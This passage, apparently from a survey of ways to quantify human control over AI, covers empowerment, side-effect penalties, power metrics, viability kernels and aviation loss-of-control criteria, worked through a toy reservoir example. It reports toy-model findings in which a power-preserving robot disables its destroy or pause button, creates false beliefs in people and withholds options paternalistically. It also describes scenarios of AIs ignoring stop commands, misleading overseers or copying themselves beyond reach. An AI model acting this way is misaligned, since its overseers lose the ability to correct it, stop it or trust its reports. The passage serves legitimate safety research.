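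The variance substitute did not survive harder problems. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, repeated the grid experiment with up to 10 blocks, and on the harder versions Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Their own method trains a neural network to estimate how much the human's current action changes the probabilities of future states, then rewards the assistant for making that difference large. They also tested it in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, with a program that imitates human play in the human's place. The average scores were:

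| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Inferring the human's reward | Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen, though no real people took part in the tests. The random assistant roughly matched or beat both older methods everywhere, so it is the fairer comparison, and the new method's gains over it are more modest.

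Myers and colleagues also dropped the maximum and used the mutual information under the policies that the human and the assistant actually follow, which they call *effective empowerment*. This is easier to estimate, because the data come from actual behaviour, but it again depends on habits, as the last column of the reservoir table shows. The misled human never commands a stop, so the value falls from 1.37 bits to 1.00. That value does not establish deception, because it would also be 1.00 in Responsive if the dam were never unsound, since the human would never command a stop there either. Disabling the stop command in that case would leave the value at 1.00, so effective empowerment would not detect a broken override that nobody uses.

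The results also depend on the starting point. The figures in the table start from the evening before, when nobody knows what the report will be. If the calculation starts just after the report, the human's response to "unsound" is certain and carries no information. The average is then 0.9 bits in Responsive and 1.0 in Overseer misled. An AI that maximised this version would score higher by lying about the dam than by telling the truth. An AI that maximised ordinary one-day empowerment would be indifferent, since both situations score 1.58.

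### Helping one person at another's expense

All of these assistants served a single person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. In their simulations, a user and a bystander each walked to a series of goals in a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes, while an AI assistant learned to help the user. They measured effective empowerment three steps ahead and added it up over each episode. By their definition, the assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total is lower than with an assistant that acts at random.

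They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability and trained assistants with two different objectives. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Maximise the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal and help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
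| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The gap between the objectives was statistically significant only in the last two rows, where maximising empowerment was less harmful. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the assistant predicts the user's future. The empowerment-maximising assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had little reason to freeze them. An assistant pursuing the user's inferred goal probably treated the bystander's movements as a nuisance.

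In some layouts the assistant harmed the bystander by pushing boxes towards the bystander's goal, which it could not pull back, and then standing on the goal for the rest of the episode. In others the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did nothing for the user. Whether the second case is disempowerment depends on the baseline. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so an assistant that leaves it alone scores worse than the random one, although it took nothing away from the bystander.

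One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals as a result. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give each person, because the definition of empowerment doesn't specify it. The experiments show that one person's empowerment can rise because another's has fallen. But they used small grids and simulated people, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants would disempower bystanders.

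### Trivial choices, horizons and too many options

Empowerment is 1 bit for a choice of wallpaper and 1 bit for a choice of government, if each offers two equally reliable outcomes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how this can badly mislead an assistant that maximises empowerment. In its example, a person has one of four possible goals and three time steps. Under the first policy, the assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip one or none of seven switches at each step. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Under the second policy, the switches don't work, but the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all. That gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. The assistant therefore chooses the first policy, and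 adding switches can make this preference arbitrarily strong.

The usual reply is to count only the parts of the state that matter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor", a matrix that selects the components an agent cares about. Some choice like this is unavoidable. The evening state in the reservoir model includes the command, and if that counted as part of the outcome, even Commands ignored would score 1.58 bits, because the log would record every order the AI disregarded. A narrow sensor can also sharpen the measure. If the only outcome that counts is whether the AI ran or halted, Responsive scores 1 bit and Stop ignored scores 0. But whoever chooses the sensor supplies much of the definition of control. Another reply is to list goals people might have and measure how well they could attain each one, as goal-based measures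 of power do.

Myers and colleagues prove that the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the average reward that the human obtains, so high empowerment guarantees a certain level of reward. This does not answer the objection, because the proof assumes that the human's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world. Under that assumption no state is trivial, but the switchboard example depends on trivial states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show, without this assumption, that empowerment is an upper limit on how much an observer could learn from the course of events about which goal a person was pursuing. A value near 0 is therefore good evidence that people's goals make little difference to what happens, but a high value is only weak evidence that they make a large difference.

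Empowerment also depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose the AI will change the reservoir from Responsive to Commands ignored tonight. This morning, one-day empowerment is still 1.58 bits. Two-day empowerment is 0, because tomorrow evening the water will be high and the AI running whatever the human does on either day. Without the change, it would be 2 bits, since after two days the water could be low or high and the AI running or halted. Counting whole histories rather than only final states, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do, gives 3.17 bits without the change and 1.58 with it. A long horizon can detect an upcoming loss of empowerment, but the model must predict the AI's behaviour further ahead, and the number of action sequences grows exponentially.

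Empowerment depends just as much on how the world is divided into states. If the human could set the water anywhere on a 10-metre gauge, empowerment would be 9.97 bits with the gauge marked in centimetres (1,001 readings) and 13.29 bits with it marked in millimetres (10,001 readings), even though the human's power over the water would be the same. With perfectly exact readings, empowerment would be infinite. Researchers who work with continuous quantities avoid this by adding noise to the sensor and limiting how forceful the actions can be. They then use water-filling, a procedure that divides the available effort among the directions in which actions affect the future. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) still uses water-filling, combined with a search for the average actions that give the largest value. The result is finite but depends on how much noise is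 assumed.

If only comparisons matter, fixing the horizon and the gauge in advance makes them fair for the five reservoir situations as they stand, but this can fail when situations differ in kind. For example, in another version of Stop ignored, the human could set any level on the 10-metre gauge. This version would have 1 bit of empowerment and rank below Responsive if the model recorded only "low" or "high". If the model recorded centimetres, it would have 9.97 bits and rank far above Responsive, although the human still could not stop the AI.

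Finally, more options are not always better for the person who has them. Heitzig and Potham (2026) object in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that the empowerment literature does not account for bounded rationality, meaning the limits on what people can work out and keep in mind. A control panel with 1,000 buttons that all do different things gives its operator almost 10 bits of empowerment, even if the operator could never learn what they do. People also give up options deliberately. Myers and colleagues mention a couple who have far fewer choices of holiday after having a child, and nobody would want an assistant to obstruct them for that reason.

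However, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) cites studies in which people performing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when empowerment was high. These findings are a reason to prefer some influence to very little, but they don't show that people keep benefiting as their influence grows. A person with N possible goals needs at most log₂ N bits to act on them, so capacity beyond that doesn't help with those goals.

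The objection applies most to an AI that tries to maximize empowerment, and less to a safety specification that only sets a minimum. In the reservoir, a verifier could easily check a minimum of 1.5 bits a day. That minimum would rule out Stop ignored and Commands ignored, but would allow the AI to mislead the overseer or to make every shutdown cut off the city's water.

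## Counting options and attainable goals

When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes a person can bring about. Economists who study freedom of choice arrived at much the same count without using information theory. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu asked which of two menus gives a person more freedom, whatever that person would pick. They considered three axioms:

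- All menus with a single item give the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- A menu of two items gives more freedom than a menu with only one of the two.
- If the same new item joins two menus, the comparison between them stays as it was.

The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms orders menus by how many items they contain. The first axiom implies that a menu with only tea ranks equal to a menu with only coffee. The third keeps the two equal when water is added to both, and repeating this step makes all menus of the same size equal. The second axiom then puts larger menus above smaller ones. In the reservoir example, counting the human's daily options ranks the five situations in the same order as empowerment does.

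Amartya Sen objected that this ranking ignores how good the options are, so three dreadful options give a person as much freedom as three excellent ones. The third axiom is doubtful because it ignores how similar the options are. A red car adds a lot to a menu that contains only a train, but very little to one that contains only a blue car. Empowerment also ignores both the worth of options and their similarity.

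### Options that belong to the AI

AI researchers began measuring options for a different purpose, which was to stop robots from causing side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a robot that carries a box across a room to avoid breaking a vase on the way, without anyone having to list vases among the things it must not break. They subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

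r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here d measures how far the actual state has moved from a baseline state s′, and β sets how much that matters. To define d, they first define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ], over all policies of the AI,

where N is the number of steps the AI takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the AI is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is then the average loss of reachability over all states x:

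d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Older methods penalized the AI only for losing the ability to return to the baseline, so breaking a hundred vases brought no larger penalty than breaking one. With the average, the penalty grows as the AI breaks more vases.

Some baselines give the AI bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, a robot in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is what would have happened if the robot had never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the actual state with what would have happened if the AI had skipped only its latest action.

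*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, replaces states with reward functions. Let V_r(s) be the most reward the AI could collect from state s if r were its objective. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the penalty is the average change in these values over a set 𝓡 of reward functions:

d(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) Σᵣ |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|

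The reward functions need not resemble anything people want. Even randomly generated ones make the AI behave conservatively, according to Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The absolute value means that the AI is also penalized for gaining abilities. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) says this helps avoid giving the AI an incentive to preserve or manipulate particular capabilities.

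If one averages V_r over random reward functions, the result is a measure of power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which Turner wrote with four others, defines it as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_r(s) − r(s)],

where the first factor turns a total into an average per step. Suppose that each state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely, and that the agent is very patient. An agent that can settle in any of n states then has a POWER of n/(n + 1), which is the expected value of the largest of n draws. The main theorems say that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. An appendix gives exceptions, where an action that leads to more POWER is no more likely to be optimal.

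In these papers, all three measures apply to the AI's options. In the reservoir, let the state be the current situation, with "off" as a sixth state. The AI can reach all six states from Responsive, but only two from each of the other situations. Moving from Responsive to any of those situations therefore carries a relative-reachability penalty of 4/6, or 0.67, with no discounting, and reduces the AI's POWER from 6/7 to 2/3. Switching itself off instead carries a penalty of 0.83 and leaves a POWER of 1/2. Either measure would therefore give the AI a reason not to break the stop command, but a stronger reason not to switch itself off.

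The protection also exists only because, in this model, every loss of human control closes off options for the AI. If an AI copied itself onto computers its owners could not reach, it would gain options while they lost control of it. Relative reachability does not penalize gains in options, so it would not penalize the copying, although attainable utility preservation might.

One can also calculate POWER for the human. If each of the day's three outcomes has an independent random reward, the human's POWER is 3/4 in Responsive, Overseer misled and Shutdown costly; 2/3 in Stop ignored; and 1/2 in Commands ignored. A human with no influence still has a POWER of 1/2, because each outcome's reward is 1/2 on average.

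### Goals that a person can attain

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham measure options from the person's perspective. They set out their approach in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026). The formulas below follow the later version.

A goal g is a set of states that a person h might want the world to be in. The person's *goal-attainment capability* C is 1 if the world is already in such a state and 0 if events have ended without reaching one. Otherwise it is

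C(s, g) = γₕ · E[C(s′, g)],

where s′ is the next state and γₕ is a discount factor just below 1. So C is roughly the probability that the person would attain g if they pursued it, with a deduction for delay. The expectation does not assume the best possible strategy. It uses a model of what this person would actually do with that goal, including their mistakes, habits and false beliefs. This is the main difference from empowerment, and it is why the measure can register deception at all.

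*Individual power* combines the capabilities for all the goals on a list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over the goals g

The paper derives this form from axioms. If the order of the goals does not matter, more capability is always better, goals on which two situations agree do not affect their comparison, and adding an impossible goal changes nothing, then power must depend on a sum of some function of C. To reward reliability, another axiom requires power to increase when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which makes the function curve upwards. If discounting every capability equally also never changes a ranking, the function must be C^ζ with ζ greater than 1. The logarithm comes from requiring power to add up across parts of life that do not affect each other.

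With ζ = 2, a person who can attain either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power. A person with four goals, each attainable with probability 1/2, has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. If exactly one of k goals must come true, a person has log₂ k bits when they fully control which one it is, 0 bits when the outcome is fixed, and −log₂ k bits when chance picks the outcome with equal probabilities.

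If every attainable goal can be reached with certainty, I is the logarithm of the number of these goals. The axioms closely resemble Pattanaik and Xu's, and Sen's objection applies to them too.

The next step aggregates over people:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I(s)), summed over people

The parameter ξ sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have an aggregate power of 1 bit. If one has 1 bit and the other 3, the aggregate falls to 0.68, and if one has nothing, it is negative however powerful the other becomes. By this measure, it would therefore be a loss if control passed to a few people. But with ξ = 1, gains to many others can still make up for taking someone's last bit, although a gain to only one other person who starts with 1 bit cannot. To protect one person's last bit against gains to everyone else alive, ξ would have to be about 33.

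Long-term power L then aggregates over time and uncertainty:

L(sₜ) = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^(u−t) · 2^(−η P(sᵤ)))^ρ], summed over all times u from t on

The discount factor γᵣ sets how much weight the robot gives to the future. Positive values of η and ρ make it prefer steady power to fluctuating power and predictable power to uncertain power. The axioms do not require these preferences. They allow three families of formulas for time and three for uncertainty, and in each case the paper picks the family that gives the robot the intended incentives. The formula for C also involved what the paper calls a pragmatic choice of the simplest option.

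The robot is then more likely to choose actions that lead to a higher L. It does not always choose the action with the highest L, because Heitzig and Potham expect their metric to miss some aspects of power, and fully maximising it could badly damage those aspects.

### Four goals for the reservoir

The reservoir example uses ζ = 2, ignores discounting and covers one day, starting the evening before. The human might have any of four goals for that day: the AI runs with the level low, the AI runs with the level high, the AI is off, or the AI runs if the dam is sound and is off otherwise. The table shows the human's capability for each goal and the resulting individual power.

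| Situation | Running at low | Running at high | Off | Running if sound, off if unsound | Individual power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 bits |
| Shutdown costly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 bits |
| Overseer misled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.93 bits |
| Stop ignored | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.49 bits |
| Commands ignored | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.86 bits |

This order is more sensible than the one empowerment gives, since Overseer misled now ranks below Responsive. Power also falls from 2 bits to 1 if, without the human's knowledge, *low* raises the water and *high* lowers it, while empowerment stays the same.

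However, lying about the dam reduces power by only 0.07 bits. A human with the fourth goal is told every morning that the dam is sound, lets the AI run, and is right to do so on 90% of days. The other three goals do not depend on the report. If the dam were unsound on only 1% of days, power would be 1.99 bits, so the measure is least sensitive to deception about rare dangers, which may be the worst ones. It is a little more sensitive over longer periods. If each goal has to hold every day for a week, the misled human attains the fourth with probability 0.9⁷, or 0.48, and power falls to 1.69 bits. But power can never fall below log₂ 3, or 1.58, because the other three goals remain attainable.

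The other surprise is that Commands ignored scores 0.86 bits although the human has no influence. C measures whether a goal would come true if the human pursued it, even if pursuing it makes no difference. The water is always high, so a human who wants it high succeeds every time. Using goals of which exactly one comes true avoids this. With only the first three goals, Commands ignored scores 0, but each of the five scores then equals empowerment, and the lie does not lower the score.

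Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a formula that does allow for chance. Let p be the probability that a person attains the goal they are pursuing. Let q be the probability that a goal picked at random from the list comes true whether or not the person wanted it, which is the average number of goals that come true divided by the number on the list. They compare the two with

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

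which is 0 when p = q. If the four goals are equally likely, this gives 1.21 bits in Responsive and Shutdown costly, 1.05 in Overseer misled, 0.19 in Stop ignored and 0 in Commands ignored, where p and q are both 0.475. For the reservoir these values are better than any of the earlier ones. They still miss the cost of shutdown, and the formula is also positive when people do *worse* than chance, so one has to check which of p and q is larger. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose it for monitoring how much power the users of a deployed system retain, and not as something for an AI to maximise. It requires records of which goal each person was pursuing.

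All of these values depend on the list of goals. Shutdown costly scores as well as Responsive only because no goal includes the city's water supply. If "off" becomes "off, with the city supplied", and the fourth goal changes in the same way, Shutdown costly falls to 1.49 bits. Adding trivial goals raises scores. With 16 more goals about the colour of the control-room lights, all of them always attainable, Responsive would score 4.32 bits and Commands ignored 4.15. *A Fair Objective* acknowledges that a list can distort the measure by splitting some goals into many more variants than others. An appendix suggests making every possible state a goal, which removes the choice of list but makes the result depend on how finely the model divides the world into states.

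### What a power-preserving robot would do

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid world, where a locked door separated a simulated human from most of the squares the human might want to reach. The robot received no information about which square was the goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way.

Their other results come from mathematical analysis of toy models, and many are attractive. The robot offers a limited menu, because people with too many options make mistakes. If β measures how reliably a person picks the right item, the best number of options is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), or about 19 for β = 3 and ζ = 2. This limit addresses the objection that empowerment favours control panels with 1,000 buttons. The robot also commits in advance to what each command will do, so that people can plan.

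It asks for confirmation too. Suppose that a person gives or confirms the wrong order 10% of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability for the intended task is 0.891. One request for confirmation raises it to 0.964, and a second lowers it to 0.958, so the robot asks once. (In the 2025 version it asked twice, because the formula left out part of the delay.)

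The results on shutdown are more worrying. *A Fair Objective* considers a robot that has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either one. A working button adds to the person's power, because the person might want to use it. But a paused robot cannot help until someone restarts it, and a destroyed robot can never help again. For most parameter values, the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button.

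The robot may disable even the pause button if it expects the person to use it too often. In one simulation, the person has a power of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot keeps the button working if it expects the person to use it on fewer than about 1 step in 11. The paper states these powers in bits, but its calculation treats them as effective numbers of goals, as the 2025 version did. If they were bits, the definition of L with ξ = η = ρ = 1 would put the threshold near 1 step in 1,000. A robot that believes it is very helpful therefore has a strong reason to disable its pause button as well.

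The robot can also be paternalistic. In the 2025 version, it controls access to a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma. For a person with 100 attainable goals, it withholds the pill unless the probability that they will take it is below about one in a million per step.

It may even mislead people about each other. In a two-player game, each player has one goal and chooses whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives each player's chance of attaining their goal.

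| Choices | Person 1 | Person 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Person 1 cooperates, person 2 defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| Person 1 defects, person 2 cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

If both predict each other correctly, one cooperates and the other defects. If each wrongly believes that the other will defect, both cooperate, since 1/3 is better than 1/6. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, aggregate power is −3.32 bits in the first case and −1.83 bits in the second, so the robot prefers to create the false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham say that the better overall outcome might justify this. The example shows that true beliefs count in their measure only as a means to attaining goals. A lie increases power here, although it slightly reduces power in the reservoir example.

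### Whether preserving power preserves control over the AI

A robot that disables its destroy button to keep helping people may leave them with more power but less control over the robot. The same can happen in the reservoir example. Suppose the AI in the Stop ignored case also generates electricity and irrigates fields whenever people ask, which adds two goals they are certain to attain if they choose them. Individual power rises to 2.27 bits, compared with 2.00 bits in the Responsive case without these services, even though nobody can stop the AI. The formula has to allow this because one of its axioms treats all goals alike, including the goal of stopping the AI.

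The measure also does not count the robot's own power. In another 2025 example, the robot opens boxes of switches that each control some part of the world. The person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands those over and keeps the rest, because handing them over would take time. Both gain power, but the robot gains more because it ends up with more switches.

People can also lose power without losing control over an AI. If they order a robot to demolish their only bridge and it obeys, they have fewer attainable goals afterwards but just as much control over the robot.

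Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot refuses shutdown or misleads people only when this increases aggregate human power, so it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable. Under the goal-based definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, people who can reliably get what they want may indeed have lost nothing important. But the reply depends on the robot's world model and list of goals being correct, and people want an off switch largely in case the model or the list is wrong. A robot that uses its own model to decide whether the switch is worth keeping will tend to undervalue the switch when the model exaggerates how helpful the robot is.

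An appendix to *A Fair Objective* suggests remedying this by making the robot assume a small probability at every step that it will become corrupt and start minimising human power. That would give it a reason to keep the switch working, but the strength of that reason depends on the probability, which someone has to choose.

The paper also suggests using the metric to constrain a robot that has some other task. The robot would be allowed to take an action only if expected long-term power afterwards were at least as high as if today's aggregate power lasted forever. A verifier could in principle check this constraint, which would forbid many irreversible losses but still let the robot trade the stop command for electricity and irrigation.

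Restricting the list to goals about the AI itself, such as "the AI runs" and "the AI is off", would rule out that trade. Responsive then scores 1 bit and Stop ignored scores 0, whatever other services the AI provides. But Overseer misled also scores 1 bit, because the human can still switch the AI off, even though they don't know when to do it.

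## Controllability of chosen variables

Control engineers usually choose a few important quantities, such as speed or temperature, and ask whether an operator can control them, rather than listing the goals the operator might have. For AI, this means choosing the variables people most need to control and checking whether they can still do so.

### Kalman's rank test

Rudolf Kalman gave the standard definition around 1960. A system is *controllable* if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. The test is simplest for linear systems, which have the form

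x′ = Ax + Bu.

Here x lists the n variables, x′ gives their values one step later, and u is the operator's input. The matrix A describes how the variables affect one another, and B describes how the input affects them after one step. The input's effect after two steps is given by AB, after three by A²B, and so on. Kalman's test places B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side in a single matrix. The system is controllable exactly when that matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are linearly independent.

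Suppose an operator can change the net flow of water into a reservoir, x₂, but cannot set the level, x₁, directly:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂, x₂′ = x₂ + u

Then B is (0, 1) and AB is (1, 1). These are independent, so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. Starting from a steady level with no flow, the operator can raise the level by 5 in two days by setting u to 5 and then to −5.

Now suppose one pipe fills two reservoirs equally, so that x₁′ = x₁ + u and x₂′ = x₂ + u. B and AB are both (1, 1), so the rank is 1. The operator can bring either reservoir to any level but cannot change the difference between the two levels. Checking each variable separately would not reveal this limit.

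A system that fails the test has some combination of variables that people cannot steer at all. A system that passes may still be hard or impossible to control in practice, because the test allows inputs of any size. If u can be at most 1 in size, raising the level by 5 takes five days instead of two. In an unstable system, the limit can make recovery impossible. The system x′ = 2x + u passes the test, but with the same limit on u, nobody can bring x back down once it exceeds 1. From 1.5, the lowest values the operator can reach are 2 on the next step, then 3, then 5.

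The test also leaves out opponents. Let x′ = x + h + a, where h is the human's input and a is the AI's. The human's input passes the rank test, but an AI that sees h and sets a = −h cancels everything the human does.

The test also does not cover what people know. Control theory has a companion property for this, *observability*, which holds if an operator can work out the state from the sensor readings. Observability has a similar rank test, but that test assumes that the readings depend on the state in a known way, which is not true if an AI writes false reports.

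### Keeping a variable in a safe set

People often need only to keep a variable within limits, not to be able to move it to any value. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory for such problems. Let K be the set of acceptable states. The *viability kernel* of K is the set of states from which some choice of inputs keeps the system in K forever.

*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) describes a procedure for finding the kernel. It starts with all of K, deletes every state from which no input leads to a state still in the set, and repeats until nothing changes. For x′ = 2x + u with u between −1 and 1 and K = [−3, 3], the first pass leaves [−2, 2], the second [−1.5, 1.5] and the third [−1.25, 1.25]. The intervals shrink towards [−1, 1], which is the kernel. A state of 2.5 is within the limits now, but x will be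 at least 4 at the next step whatever the operator does.

The *discriminating kernel* adds an opponent. It contains the states from which people can keep the system in K whatever the opponent does. Which states qualify can depend on who chooses first. In the definition in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023), people need a suitable input for each possible course of the disturbance, so they may choose knowing what the opponent will do. For systems that move in steps, *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) favors the more cautious order, in which the opponent chooses second. The calculations below use that order because it suits an AI that reads people's commands before it acts.

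Take x′ = x + h + a again, with one step a day, h between −1 and 1, and safe set [−3, 3]. If a is between −0.5 and 0.5, the kernel is the whole interval. Even at x = 3, the human can choose h = −1, so the next value is at most 2.5. If a can be anywhere between −2 and 2, the first pass leaves [−2, 2], the second leaves [−1, 1] and the third leaves nothing. The kernel is then empty, and the AI can push x out of the safe set within three days from any starting point.

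The kernel is the whole interval if the AI's limit is no greater than the human's, but empty if it is even slightly greater. An AI with a limit of 1.1 would need 21 days to push x from the middle of the interval to outside it, so a kernel calculated for the next 20 days would not be empty. As with empowerment, the result depends on how far ahead one looks.

The discriminating kernel requires only a bound on what the AI could do, not the prediction of its behavior that empowerment requires. This suits guaranteed safe AI, because a verifier could check a specification such as "the AI's influence on x never exceeds 1 per day", and the kernel justifies setting the limit at 1.

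However, a kernel measures only safety. If x′ = x/2, then x never leaves the safe set, so the kernel is the whole interval even though nobody can influence x. One can rule this out by requiring that people be able to bring x to any of several targets and hold it there. When a is at most 0.5, people can bring x to within 0.5 of any level between −2.5 and 2.5 and keep it there. This is similar to counting attainable goals, except that people must be able to attain each goal even if the AI does its best to stop them.

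### The reservoir again

In the reservoir model, the natural variables are the water level and whether the AI is running. A day is dangerous if the AI runs while the dam is unsound, and the safe set contains all other days. The table shows what the human could do with the best available strategy.

| Situation | Can set the level | Can halt the AI | Can always prevent dangerous days if the situation stays the same | Can always prevent them whatever the AI does overnight |
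| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overseer misled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown costly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop ignored | Yes | No | No | No |
| Commands ignored | No | No | No | No |

In the last column, which corresponds to the discriminating kernel, Responsive surprisingly fails while Overseer misled passes. Responsive fails because the AI can disable the stop command tonight, so the human has control today only as long as the AI leaves that command alone. Overseer misled passes because the AI can make no further changes there except to switch itself off, and the human can stay safe by commanding a stop every day. If a specification forbade the overnight changes, Responsive would pass too.

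A stricter safe set corrects some of these verdicts. If the city must also have water every day, Shutdown costly fails, because on an unsound day the human has to choose between danger and a dry city. Overseer misled passes even if the AI must run on every sound day. That requirement rules out stopping the AI every day, but the usual definition of the kernel lets people base their inputs on the complete state, including the condition of the dam, so they can still use the strategy "stop on unsound days". Detecting the deception requires restricting people to strategies that depend only on what they can see.

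### Why kernels are expensive to compute

The deletion procedure is easy on a line, but for most systems a computer has to divide the state space into a grid and check each cell. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 cells, six need a trillion, and ten need 10²⁰. At a billion cells per second, each pass over the ten-variable grid would take about 3,000 years.

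Liniger and Lygeros faced this problem with miniature race cars, which had to go as fast as possible without leaving the track. They reduced their model of a car from six variables to four by treating the motion as a series of short segments at constant velocity. They then computed the kernel in advance so that the car's planner could use it while driving.

A grid also introduces rounding errors. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out that a kernel computed on a finite grid may include unsafe states, which would be a serious flaw in a proof of safety. Liniger and Lygeros solved this by treating the rounding error as an opponent and computing a discriminating kernel. Their cars then drove more safely, with slightly longer lap times.

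Some methods for special cases need less computation. For linear systems, one can use simple shapes such as ellipsoids instead of grids. One can also split a system into parts and compute a kernel for each. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) shows that treating one part's influence on another as a worst-case disturbance gives a set that lies inside the true kernel. Every state in that set is safe, but the set may omit other safe states. An economy has many parts that influence one another strongly, so this approach could easily find no safe states even if some exist.

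### Loss of control in flight

Aviation is the best precedent for quantifying "loss of control". Like AI policy, it began with confusion over what the term meant. *Loss of Control In Flight* (Bromfield and Landry, 2019) compares the official definitions. The International Air Transport Association counts only cases where the aircraft could not recover, while a joint US government and industry safety team counts any significant unintended departure from controlled flight. Pilots tend to report a loss of control when the aircraft does not respond as they expect, so the reports also depend on the pilots' experience.

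In 2004, Wilborn and Foster proposed a measurable definition. They drew five *envelopes*, each of which marks the normal range of two flight variables.

| Envelope | Variables | What a departure may indicate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adverse aerodynamics | Angle of attack and sideslip angle | A stall, or a roll caused by sideslip |
| Unusual attitude | Bank angle (normal from −45° to 45°) and pitch angle (−10° to 25°) | An extreme roll, or the nose too high or too low |
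| Structural integrity | Load factor and airspeed | Overloading or excessive speed |
| Dynamic pitch control | Pitch angle plus one second's change at the current rate, and the pilot's pitch command | The nose moving against the pilot's command |
| Dynamic roll control | Bank angle plus one second's change at the current rate, and the pilot's roll command | The aircraft rolling against the pilot's command |

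*Aircraft Accident Prevention*, by Kwatny, Dongmo and colleagues, reports that Wilborn and Foster based their criteria for loss of control on 24 data sets from loss-of-control incidents. Stalls triggered 11 of these and sideslip-induced rolls another 6. Under the criteria, a manoeuvre that goes outside three or more envelopes counts as a loss of control, and one that goes outside two is borderline. Normal manoeuvres rarely go outside more than one.

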